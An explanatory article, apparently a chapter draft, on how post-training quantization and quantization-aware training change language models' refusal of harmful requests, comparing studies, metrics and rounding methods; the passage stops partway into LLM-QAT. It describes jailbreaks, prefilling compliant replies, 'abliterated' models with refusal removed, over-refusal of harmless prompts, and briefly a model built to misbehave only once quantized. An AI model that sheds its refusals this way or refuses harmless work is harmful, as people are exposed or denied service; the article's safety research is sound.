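# Safety loss in quantized language models: post-training quantization compared with quantization-aware training

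## Quantization, refusal training and how a loss of safety is measured

Quantization makes a neural network smaller by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Large language models are too big for most of the hardware people own at the precision used in training, so the chat models that run on laptops and phones are usually compressed copies, often made by a third party. The developer tested the original model, and those tests don't show whether a copy still refuses a request for, say, instructions for a weapon. Findings so far are mixed. Some copies refuse less often than their originals, some about as often, and a few more often.

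Developers can make a quantized copy by rounding the finished model's numbers, or by training the model further while simulating the rounding, so that the numbers adjust to it. Researchers disagree about which method reduces safety more.

### Weights, activations and memory

A language model processes text through a series of matrix multiplications. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed afterward. Activations are the intermediate results of the multiplications, so they vary with the input text.

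Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, known as full precision in the quantization literature. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB of memory for the weights alone. The same weights need 8 GB at 8 bits, 4 GB at 4 bits and 2 GB at 2 bits. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit copy and its activations, but not the original.

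Real files come out somewhat larger. The manual of llama.cpp's *quantize*, a free tool that converts models for home use, gives measurements for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta (sizes converted here to GB; a token is a word or a piece of one):

| Format | Size by arithmetic | Size of the file | True bits per weight | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 16 GB | 16.1 GB | 16.0 | 29 |
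| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 8 GB | 8.5 GB | 8.5 | 51 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 4 GB | 4.9 GB | 4.9 | 72 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 2 GB | 3.2 GB | 3.2 | 80 |

The "2-bit" file uses more than three bits per weight on average, partly because it also stores the constants needed to undo the rounding, and partly because the tool gives some matrices more bits than others by default. Only generation was faster; processing the prompt was slightly slower at 4 bits than at 16. Large operators, like laptop owners, quantize models to fit them into limited memory. NVIDIA used 4-bit weights to fit the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 onto two of its H200 processors; at 16 bits, those weights would take 810 GB.

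### Rounding three weights by hand

The commonest scheme is uniform quantization, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out in full. In its simplest form it takes a weight w and a scale s and computes

q = round(w / s), with restored value ŵ = s · q.

The file stores the integer q. The scale s is the rounding step, the distance between neighbouring values that a restored weight can take. With b bits, q ranges from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, so at 4 bits it is one of the sixteen integers from −8 to 7.

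Take s = 0.1 and the weights 0.34, −0.27 and 0.04. Dividing by the step gives 3.4, −2.7 and 0.4; rounding gives 3, −3 and 0; multiplying back gives 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The third weight has vanished. Covering roughly the same range with 8 bits allows a step sixteen times finer, while 2 bits leave only four values and force a step four times coarser:

| Original weight | 8 bits, s = 0.00625 | 4 bits, s = 0.1 | 2 bits, s = 0.4 |
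|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 54 → 0.3375 | 3 → 0.3 | 1 → 0.4 |
| −0.27 | −43 → −0.26875 | −3 → −0.3 | −1 → −0.4 |
| 0.04 | 6 → 0.0375 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

For weights inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step. Weights outside it are clipped to the nearest end of the range. At 4 bits, for example, a weight of 0.93 would need the integer 9 but gets 7, which converts back to 0.7. Increasing the step s reduces this clipping error but increases the rounding error for the other weights. Rounding can also erase the difference between two weights. At 4 bits, 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3, so the quantized copy loses any useful difference between them that training produced.

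If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single large outlier would force a coarse step on every weight, so most tools give each small group of weights its own scale. This takes extra space. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, counted 4.5 bits per weight for a 4-bit format with groups of 64 weights, and 5.0 with groups of 32.

### Bit-width notation and the two routes

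Activations can be rounded in the same way as weights, and a short code records what a given method rounds. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the format of NVIDIA's two-processor version of Llama 3.1. W4A4 means both are 4-bit. W4A16 mainly saves memory. W4A4 also allows the multiplications to run in low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute, but adds a second source of error that varies with the input. W8A8, with 8-bit weights and activations, falls between the two. *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct FP8*, a model card, reports that this format cut memory by about half and made the model 1.3 times as fast. In safety studies, "4-bit" alone normally refers to the weights.

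Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained model to lower precision with little or no data and no end-to-end training. It takes little compute, and most of the compressed models that people download are made this way.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) continues to train the model while simulating low precision, so that the weights settle at values where rounding does less damage. It takes far more computation than post-training quantization and needs training data, but it usually keeps more accuracy at low bit widths.

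### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's development, teaches it only to predict the next token of ordinary text. A model at that stage may well continue a request for a poison recipe the same way it would continue a request for a cake recipe.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of a request and a good reply. Developers include harmful requests paired with refusals, and training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to open its reply to such a request with a refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to one request and mark the better one, which for a harmful request is the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then train the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference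 optimization (DPO) does without that second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, which had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF.

Refusal training makes small adjustments to the same weights that encode what the model knows about grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate refusal module that compression could leave alone. Kaya cites earlier findings that refusal concentrates in the first few tokens of a reply and that a single direction in the activations mediates it. Deleting that direction produces an "abliterated" model, which has largely stopped refusing. In Kaya's own test, Qwen2.5-3B at full precision almost never complied with harmful requests when it opened the reply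 itself, but it produced harmful content for 18.0% of 562 requests when given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply.

### Why accuracy and perplexity miss it

People who compress models mostly test them for things other than safety. The llama.cpp manual lists perplexity as a usual measure of the accuracy lost in quantization. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. The FP8 model card lists one evaluation dataset, MMLU, a set of exam questions. Neither test requires the model to refuse a request. Refusing depends on a few tokens after an unusual kind of prompt, so an average over ordinary text can stay the same while those tokens change.

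*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In nine quantized variants, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B, whose similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5 points while its refusals fell by 68. The size of that drop depends on how refusals are counted. When a model judge labelled the responses, no variant made with the same method moved by more than 51 points, though a quality check would miss even a drop of that size. All six models are small, with about 7 billion weights or fewer.

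Kaya also found the mismatch in the other direction. Among the 4-bit variants of Qwen2.5-3B, the one whose likelihood on harmless text fell the most continued harmful replies as often as the original model did. Another variant, whose likelihood fell about half as much, continued them 6.2 points more often than the original.

### What the safety measures capture

The most common direct measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. Chen and colleagues measured 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct before quantization. The rate depends on both the model and the prompts. In Kaya's tests, the full-precision Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around refusal training.

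Some benchmarks call the attack success rate (ASR) a fulfilment rate. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that this rate rose from 14.67% to 19.00% when Qwen3-4B was quantized to 4-bit integers. On 300 prompts, that is an increase from 44 fulfilled requests to 57, which is weak evidence of a safety loss, and another 4-bit method lowered the rate to 11.00%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 56.67% to 77.56%, but a simple repetition check found 42% of the 4-bit replies incoherent, compared with 3% before quantization. One reply to a request for an insult kept repeating the word "insinuating". A rising ASR can therefore include replies that would not help anyone do harm, unless scorers exclude them.

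The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the request. It does not always equal 100% minus the ASR, because a reply can also be evasive, half-compliant or gibberish. Many studies detect refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". This is fast and reproducible, but it checks only the wording, so it can miscount replies that apologise and then comply, or that decline in words not on the list. For one 4-bit Mistral-7B variant, Kadadekar found that phrase matching and a model judge differed by 65 percentage points.

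A model that refuses more often is not always safer. *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out that compression can strengthen the tendency to refuse as well as weaken it, and that harmless prompts with alarming wording can trigger needless refusals. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Careful studies therefore report over-refusal, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, alongside the ASR.

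A safety ratio is the share of all replies that a judge labels safe, whether or not they contain a refusal, so a reply that steers a worried person towards help can count as safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used this ratio in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, and also had five linguists sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error. Between full-precision Llama-3.1-8B and one 2-bit variant, the safe share fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, but the unsafe share rose only from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the remaining fall came from errors, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Treating the whole fall in the safe share as a loss of safety would therefore make the rise in unsafe replies look nearly twice as large as it was.

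Few groups can pay linguists to label replies, so most labels come from a second language model, which reads the request and the reply and applies a written rubric. The reliability of these judges varies. Kharinaev and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people on 92% of replies. Kadadekar reports 89.9% agreement, but between two model judges, which could make the same errors. Kaya compared a judge's labels with Kaya's own and found 78%, 81% and 90% agreement for three models. The judge marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while Kaya marked 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply. An ASR therefore depends partly on the judge, and the ASRs of two variants are comparable only if the same judge scored both.

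Multiple-choice safety tests don't need a judge. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions about matters such as ethics, privacy and illegal activities, and the score is the share answered correctly. This measures what a model knows about safety, so a score that stays the same after quantization does not show that the model still refuses harmful requests. The clearest evidence is again from Kharinaev and colleagues, who ran SafetyBench on the abliterated Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 73.9, the same as the original model, and did much better on the questions about illegal activities (70.5 against 46.4), yet the linguists rated 37% of its open-ended answers unsafe.

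### The question

To test whether post-training quantization or quantization-aware training causes the larger safety loss, one can quantize a single aligned full-precision model to the same bit width with each method, then give the same harmful requests to the original and both variants. Each method's safety loss is the ASR of its variant minus the ASR of the original.

Most of the evidence covers only post-training quantization, which is the only method that Kaya, Kadadekar, Kharinaev and colleagues, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested. We also can't tell from the mechanism alone which method loses more safety. Plain rounding shifts each weight inside the range by at most half a step, but it does so regardless of what that weight does. Quantization-aware training can compensate for the rounding, but to do so it has to retrain the weights responsible for refusals, usually on text chosen to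 preserve the model's usefulness.

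## Post-training quantization and its measured effect on safety

Post-training quantization algorithms differ in how they round a finished model's weights. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain different weights and refuse different requests. In 2026, researchers measured effects on safety ranging from the loss of most of a model's refusals to a small drop in harmful answers.

### How the methods choose the rounded weights

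Round-to-nearest, the method worked through by hand above, needs no data, but it ignores how much each rounding error affects the output. An error of 0.04 in a weight matters a lot if the input that weight multiplies is usually large, and hardly at all if the input is usually close to zero.

Most other methods try to preserve a layer's output instead of its individual weights. Whoever quantizes the model runs some sample text through it, often a few hundred passages, and records the inputs X that reach each layer. This text is the assisting dataset, also called calibration data. For a layer with weight matrix W, the algorithm then looks for a quantized matrix Ŵ that keeps

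‖WX − ŴX‖²

small. The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the layer's original outputs and its outputs after quantization.

GPTQ reduces this sum by error compensation. It rounds a matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each one. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by the weights 0.34 and 0.24, the rounding step is 0.1, and the two inputs almost always have the same value x. The original output is 0.58x. Round-to-nearest turns the weights into 0.3 and 0.2, giving 0.5x. GPTQ also rounds 0.34 to 0.3, but it adds the missing 0.04 to the other weight, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. The output is then 0.6x, an error of 0.02x instead of 0.08x.

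With this correction, the second weight ends up 0.06 from its original value, compared with 0.04 under plain rounding. GPTQ's output is therefore less accurate than plain rounding's on text where only the second input is nonzero.

Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ takes the size of each correction from the matrix H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs occur together in the assisting dataset. After it rounds weight i from wᵢ to ŵᵢ, it changes each remaining weight j in the same row by

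Δwⱼ = −(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) · [H⁻¹]ᵢⱼ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

where H covers only weight i and the weights not yet rounded.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights whose rounding errors affect a layer's output most. These weights belong to the small share of input channels that carry much larger values than the rest. AWQ multiplies them by a factor c before rounding and divides the matching inputs by c. Since (cw)(x/c) = wx, the output changes only through rounding. For example, with a step of 0.1, the weight 0.34 would normally round to 0.3, an error of 0.04. With c = 2, it becomes 0.68 and rounds to 0.7, which is equivalent to an original weight of 0.35, an error of 0.01. If c is too large, the scaled weights become the largest in their group, and the other weights must be rounded with a coarser step. AWQ therefore tries a range of factors and keeps those that give the lowest output error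 on the assisting dataset.

The k-quants are the low-bit formats of llama.cpp, which stores its models in a file type called GGUF. By default they use no assisting dataset and instead use extra bits for finer scales. The Q4_K format splits a block of 256 weights into eight groups of 32 and gives each group a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset. Two 16-bit numbers for the whole block convert the scales and offsets back to real values. The total is (256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 32) / 256 = 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M, the version most people download, stores most matrices in Q4_K and some of the more sensitive ones at 6 bits, so the file in the earlier table averaged 4.9 bits per weight. A user can also supply an importance matrix to show which errors matter most on some sample text.

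QUIK rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, but keeps the few channels with very large activations, and the weights that multiply them, in higher precision. It places those weight columns last before running GPTQ, so the corrections for rounding the other columns accumulate in columns that are never rounded.

At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and rounding weights one by one works badly. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which assigns one code to a group of weights. For eight weights at 2 bits each, the code has 16 bits and selects one of 65,536 patterns from a table called a codebook. Rounding the eight weights separately would allow the same number of combinations (4⁸), but the codebook's patterns don't have to lie on a regular grid, so they can be closer to the values that groups of weights tend to have.

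QuIP# uses a fixed codebook based on E8, a highly symmetric arrangement of points in eight dimensions. Before rounding, it multiplies the weight matrix by random orthogonal matrices, which spread each outlier over many weights so that the codebook fits them. AQLM learns its codebooks from the model and represents each group of weights as a sum of entries, one from each codebook.

After choosing the codes, AQLM also trains the codebooks and a few other parameters by gradient descent on the assisting dataset, so that each block of layers reproduces the original block's outputs. Quantization-aware training does something similar on a larger scale. The main difference is that quantization-aware training often fits the model to new text, whereas AQLM trains the quantized model to match the original. A study that counts AQLM as post-training quantization is therefore comparing quantization-aware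 training with a method that already includes some training. QuIP# also has an optional fine-tuning step.

None of these methods measures refusals when choosing the quantized weights. If the dataset used to guide quantization is ordinary prose, it contains few harmful requests, so an algorithm can reduce the output error on that text and still change how the model responds to a jailbreak.

### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ variants

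Researchers have been concerned about quantization's effect on safety since at least 2024, when Kumar, Kumar and colleagues discussed it together with fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*. *HarmLevelBench* (2024), which cites their paper, also examined how quantization affects alignment. By 2026 researchers were comparing several methods on the same set of models.

Kadadekar's comparison of 51 model and format pairs found the heaviest losses. It covers two Llama-3.2 models, two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and phi-2. Forty of the pairs use llama.cpp formats, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and 11 use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Each variant received 468 safety prompts, of which 220 were harmful requests or jailbreaks and the rest tested truthfulness and social bias. These are the nine variants, mentioned earlier, that kept their text quality but lost at least ten points of refusals:

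| Model | Variants that kept quality and lost refusals (change in percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ (−68.2), AWQ (−61.8), Q3_K_S (−13.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ (−22.7), GPTQ (−20.9) |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ (−15.9), GPTQ (−12.3) |
| phi-2 | GPTQ (−55.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (−12.3) |

This table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ variants and two of the 34 non-baseline llama.cpp variants. The other four AWQ and GPTQ variants also refused less often. Qwen2.5-7B lost 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 25 and 48, but its text quality also collapsed, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

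Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) advises against AWQ and GPTQ in any safety-critical application. It looks like independent confirmation, but it describes the same experiment: both documents report 51 pairs, 48,603 safety responses, and 89.9% agreement between two judges on 11,470 items. It counts as one piece of evidence with Kadadekar's paper. What it adds is the refusal rates themselves, scored by phrase matching and by a model judge:

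| Model | Scored by | Original | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | phrases | 93.6% | 90.5% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| | judge | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | phrases | 76.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| | judge | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | phrases | 84.1% | 80.0% | 59.5% | 36.4% |
| | judge | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| phi-2 | phrases | 58.6% | 55.0% | – | 3.2% |
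| | judge | 70.0% | 72.7% | – | 41.9% |

Measured losses were smaller with the judge than with phrase matching in most cases. By the judge's scoring, these four models still lost between 16 and 44 points under AWQ and GPTQ, but never more than two under Q4_K_M. Kadadekar's summary lists larger maximum changes under the judge, 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, so either the two 7B models changed more or the two documents calculate the changes differently.

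At 2 bits, the measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. The Q2_K variant of Llama-3.2-1B refused 36.8% of harmful prompts as measured by phrase matching, but 97.7% as measured by the judge. Banterhearts suggests that, for its 2-bit variants, the judge may have recognised unusually worded refusals or may have counted garbled text as refusal.

The comparison between formats also has a problem, because the baselines and the llama.cpp variants ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ variants ran in the Transformers library. Banterhearts states that the prompts and templates were identical, but any effect of switching software would still appear in these tables as an effect of AWQ or GPTQ.

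One result suggests that the switch mattered. Llama-3.2-1B's score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose by 27 points after GPTQ quantization. Banterhearts attributes the gain to compliance, since a model that complies with a harmful request writes a longer answer than one that refuses. But the quality tests used ordinary tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, which a model has little reason to refuse. Quantization also rarely makes a small model much better at these tasks. A difference in setup would explain the gain more easily, and it could also have lowered the refusal rates.

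### Small changes in most other models

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found far less damage from the same 4-bit method. The study tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. It used six sampling temperatures from 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, to 1, where its choices are more random. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses, roughly 2,000 for each of the 161 configurations.

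For seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature changed the average attack success rate only modestly, but it made individual decisions much less stable in vulnerable models. Prasad and Pal's measure of that instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. The combined effect of quantization and high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so the two did not systematically amplify each other.

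Every 8-bit variant used GPTQ and every 4-bit variant used AWQ, so any difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit results could be due to the quantization method rather than the bit width. This does not weaken the main result, which compares the 4-bit variants with their originals.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that the effect on Qwen3-4B depended on the quantization method and the type of request. Plain 4-bit rounding slightly increased compliance with harmful requests, while AWQ slightly reduced it. Compliance changed more on DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. It rose from 42.7% to 53.7% with plain rounding (from 128 to 161 of 300 prompts), but only to 45.3% with AWQ. The researchers suggest that quantization disturbs judgments about morally grey requests more than judgments about openly harmful ones. The evidence is thin because they ran each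 benchmark once and calculated no confidence intervals.

The choice of method mattered more for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Plain rounding often made its replies incoherent and lowered its score on a coding test from 41.5% to 9.2%. With AWQ at the same bit width, only 7.6% of replies were incoherent, the coding score was 38.4%, and harmful compliance rose by 3.6 points, compared with 20.9 under plain rounding.

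### Why the studies disagree

Some of the differences are noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of about 7 to 12 billion weights, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the same model refused in some runs and complied in others. A single run on a few hundred prompts can therefore show a shift of several percentage points by chance.

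Running every model at temperature 0 removes the randomness of sampling, but a tiny change in the weights can still alter one early token and therefore the rest of the reply. Kaya compared three models with 8-bit copies that predicted text almost as well as the originals. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Counting changed labels would have exaggerated the effect of quantization. It is fairer to compare the net change in the rate with the net change that a near-perfect copy produces.

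The choice of judge also affects the results. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% for Qwen3-4B using a general-purpose judge, with five worked examples in each prompt. In another experiment in the same paper, they used a larger sample from the same benchmark and the benchmark's own judge, and harmful compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1%. Both experiments found an increase, but the original model's rate was more than twice as high in the second.

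Measured safety loss also depends on the prompts. Kadadekar's Q4_K_M variant of Qwen2.5-7B refused general harmful requests as often as its baseline. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 17.8% drop in refusals of unsafe medical requests for a 4-bit version of the same model, the largest safety loss of any model tested. That version also kept its accuracy best on one of the medical exams. Elsewhere, the paper gives the worst 4-bit loss on these requests as 28.3%. The two figures would agree if the first is in percentage points and the second is the relative drop from a refusal rate of about 63%. The two studies may have used different 4-bit methods, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap between their results.

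#### Model size and the strength of refusal training

Smaller models generally lost more. By the judge's count, Llama-3.2-1B lost 37 points under AWQ and Llama-3.2-3B lost 23. By phrase matching, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 48 points under GPTQ and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ lowered the larger Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies only from 83.3% to 80.6%, a change smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

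Model size alone cannot explain how quantization affects safety. Kaya's three models all have 3 or 4 billion weights, but after the same 4-bit rounding, one became easier to push into harmful replies, another complied with fewer jailbreaks, and the third showed no significant change.

Prasad and Pal propose a different rule, that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. The best counterexample is Llama-3.2-1B. The original model refused every harmful prompt, according to the judge, but its AWQ variant refused only 62.6%. If the change of software caused most of that loss, the rule may still hold. Otherwise, a high refusal rate before quantization is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing afterward.

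Evidence about much larger models is scarce. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights, but mainly by quantizing the key-value cache, the activations that a model saves to avoid reprocessing earlier text. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by four bits between model families, so the paper concluded that no single bit width is safe for every model.

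#### Bit width

The studies nearly agree at 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit variants shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, and the judged refusal rates of Kadadekar's Q8_0 variants moved by at most 2.6 points. Results diverge at 4 bits, where the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of safety. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, was 80.0% in Q3_K_S, at about 3.5 bits per weight, but only 31.8% with AWQ, at about 4 bits per weight.

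Banterhearts suggests, as an explanation for this, that AWQ and GPTQ favour the weights that matter most for ordinary output, perhaps at the expense of those behind refusals, whereas k-quants compress all weights more evenly. Kaya's results fit this explanation poorly. Round-to-nearest treats weights as evenly as any method, yet it made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies more often. Q4_K_M did not, although it gives some matrices more bits than others.

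#### The particular build

Kaya built several variants of two models and compared each variant with the 16-bit original of the same model. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B come from the test that starts the model's reply with compliant text, and the figures for Llama-3.2-3B come from jailbreak prompts.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, change in points | Llama-3.2-3B, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
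| 8-bit round-to-nearest | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Neither column changes consistently with the number of bits, and the methods rank differently in the two models. The "failed" entry is a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that GPTQ broke. Its perplexity on the original model's replies was about 11,000 times higher than the original's, so a safety score would have been meaningless.

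The table also conflicts with Kadadekar's figures. In Kadadekar's data, AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests, AWQ barely changed the model's compliance with jailbreaks and GPTQ reduced it. Kadadekar and Kaya used different conversion tools, group sizes, prompts and software. Two people who run the AWQ algorithm on the same model can end up with different weights. Kharinaev and colleagues, who audited 66 quantized variants, also found that no method was consistently safest.

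Kaya then tested whether a build's effect depends on its exact rounding errors or only on their size. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding errors, so that the real 4-bit variant is W + E. Kaya compared it with versions that had the errors shuffled within each group of weights, versions with random noise of the same size, and a mirror image, W − E. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusals, all of these versions would shift in the same direction as the real one.

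They did not. The six random versions of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 0.4 points on average, and those of Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1. The mirror images shifted in the opposite direction to the real variants, by −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither result was significant on its own. Single random versions of Llama-3.2-3B still moved by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Rounding errors of this size can therefore push the same model several points either way, and the direction depends on which errors a build happens to contain. The three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B averaged about half of the real shift, so part of its change may come from a general sensitivity to disturbance. The experiment covers only two small models, but it offers the most direct explanation of why competent audits of the same model can disagree. (An attacker can exploit the same dependence by building a model that misbehaves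 only once quantized.)

Kaya also scaled the quantization errors up and down. With the errors halved, Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood on harmless text differed by only 0.005 per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

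## Quantization-aware training, the straight-through estimator and QLoRA

Quantization-aware training lets a model adapt to its rounding errors while it is still learning. The method needs a mathematical shortcut because ordinary training stops working when the calculation includes rounding.

### Why rounding blocks learning

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes some text and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from a target. In the backward pass, the training software computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The software then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

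Suppose the forward pass uses the rounded weight ŵ = s · round(w/s) in place of w. By the chain rule, the gradient is

dL/dw = dL/dŵ · dŵ/dw.

With a rounding step of s = 0.1, every weight w between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to ŵ = 0.2. Raising w slightly inside that range leaves ŵ at 0.2, so dŵ/dw is zero. The derivative is undefined only at midpoints such as 0.25, where ŵ jumps. The gradient is therefore zero for practically every weight, so training doesn't update the weights.

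Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied the same problem in artificial neurons that output only 0 or 1. They compared four solutions. One was the straight-through estimator (STE), which takes the gradient at the neuron's output and copies it to the input as if the threshold were not there. Applied to weights, the rule is

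forward pass: ŵ = s · round(w/s)
backward pass: dL/dw ≈ dL/dŵ.

In other words, the forward pass rounds and the backward pass ignores the rounding. (The name has a second meaning. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also uses it for a more formal estimator, derived for neurons that switch on at random. Quantization-aware training uses the simple copying rule.)

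In a simple example, a weight w of 0.24 multiplies an input of 1, the correct output is 0.3, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass rounds the weight to ŵ = 0.2, so the output is 0.1 too low and the gradient with respect to ŵ is −0.1. The STE copies that gradient to w. With a learning rate of 0.2, the update adds 0.02 and w becomes 0.26, which rounds to 0.3 in the next forward pass and gives the correct output. Applying round-to-nearest to the original weight, without this training step, would have stored 0.2.

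The software has to keep the unrounded values, 0.24 and then 0.26, throughout training, because most updates are much smaller than a rounding step and can only add up in high precision. When training ends, it rounds each weight one last time and discards the high-precision copy.

Bengio and colleagues call the estimator biased, meaning that it does not equal the true gradient on average. One consequence appears if the correct output in the example is changed to 0.27, which no allowed value matches. The weight rises from 0.24 to 0.254, which rounds to 0.3. That is too high, so the next update lowers the weight to 0.248, which rounds to 0.2 again. The weight keeps crossing the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.3, so the saved value depends on when training stops.

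The example also suggests that this kind of training may not protect refusals if the training text has no examples that require a refusal. A weight moves only if it gets a gradient from that text, so a weight that matters only for refusals stays where it was and is rounded as it would be under round-to-nearest. A weight used for both refusals and ordinary conversation does move, but towards values that work better for conversation.

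### Fake quantization in practice

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the forward half of this procedure is called fake quantization. The software rounds the weights, and optionally the activations, to mimic the intended low-bit format as closely as possible, then immediately converts them back to high precision. The backward pass stays unchanged, which amounts to using the STE. A user marks the model for fake quantization, trains it, and then converts it to the real low-bit format.

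PyTorch reports gains from quantization-aware training that are modest in absolute terms. A 4-bit Gemma3-12B lost 4.5 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and quantization-aware training recovered 2.1 of them. For the smaller Gemma3-4B, it recovered two thirds of a 1.5-point loss on a science exam. The reported tests measure accuracy and perplexity, not refusals.

In another PyTorch result, a 4-bit version of Phi-4-mini made with quantization-aware training scored nearly 17% higher on school mathematics than one made by post-training quantization. But the developers had trained the first version on school mathematics and given the second no extra training. Some of the gain may come from adapting to the rounding, and some from the extra mathematics training. Safety measurements have the same problem, since a fall in refusals could come from the rounding or from the training text.

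### LLM-QAT and the choice of training text

In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) introduced what they describe as the first method to apply quantization-aware training to large language models. The method trains all of the model's weights. They saw the choice of training text as one of the two main difficulties, because narrow text could damage the model's general abilities, and the original training data is often unavailable or too large to reuse.

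The model writes its own training text. The software picks a random first token and lets the full-precision model continue from there. It takes the most likely token for the next three to five tokens, then samples the rest according to the model's probabilities, up to a length of 1,024 tokens. About 100,000 such texts were enough.

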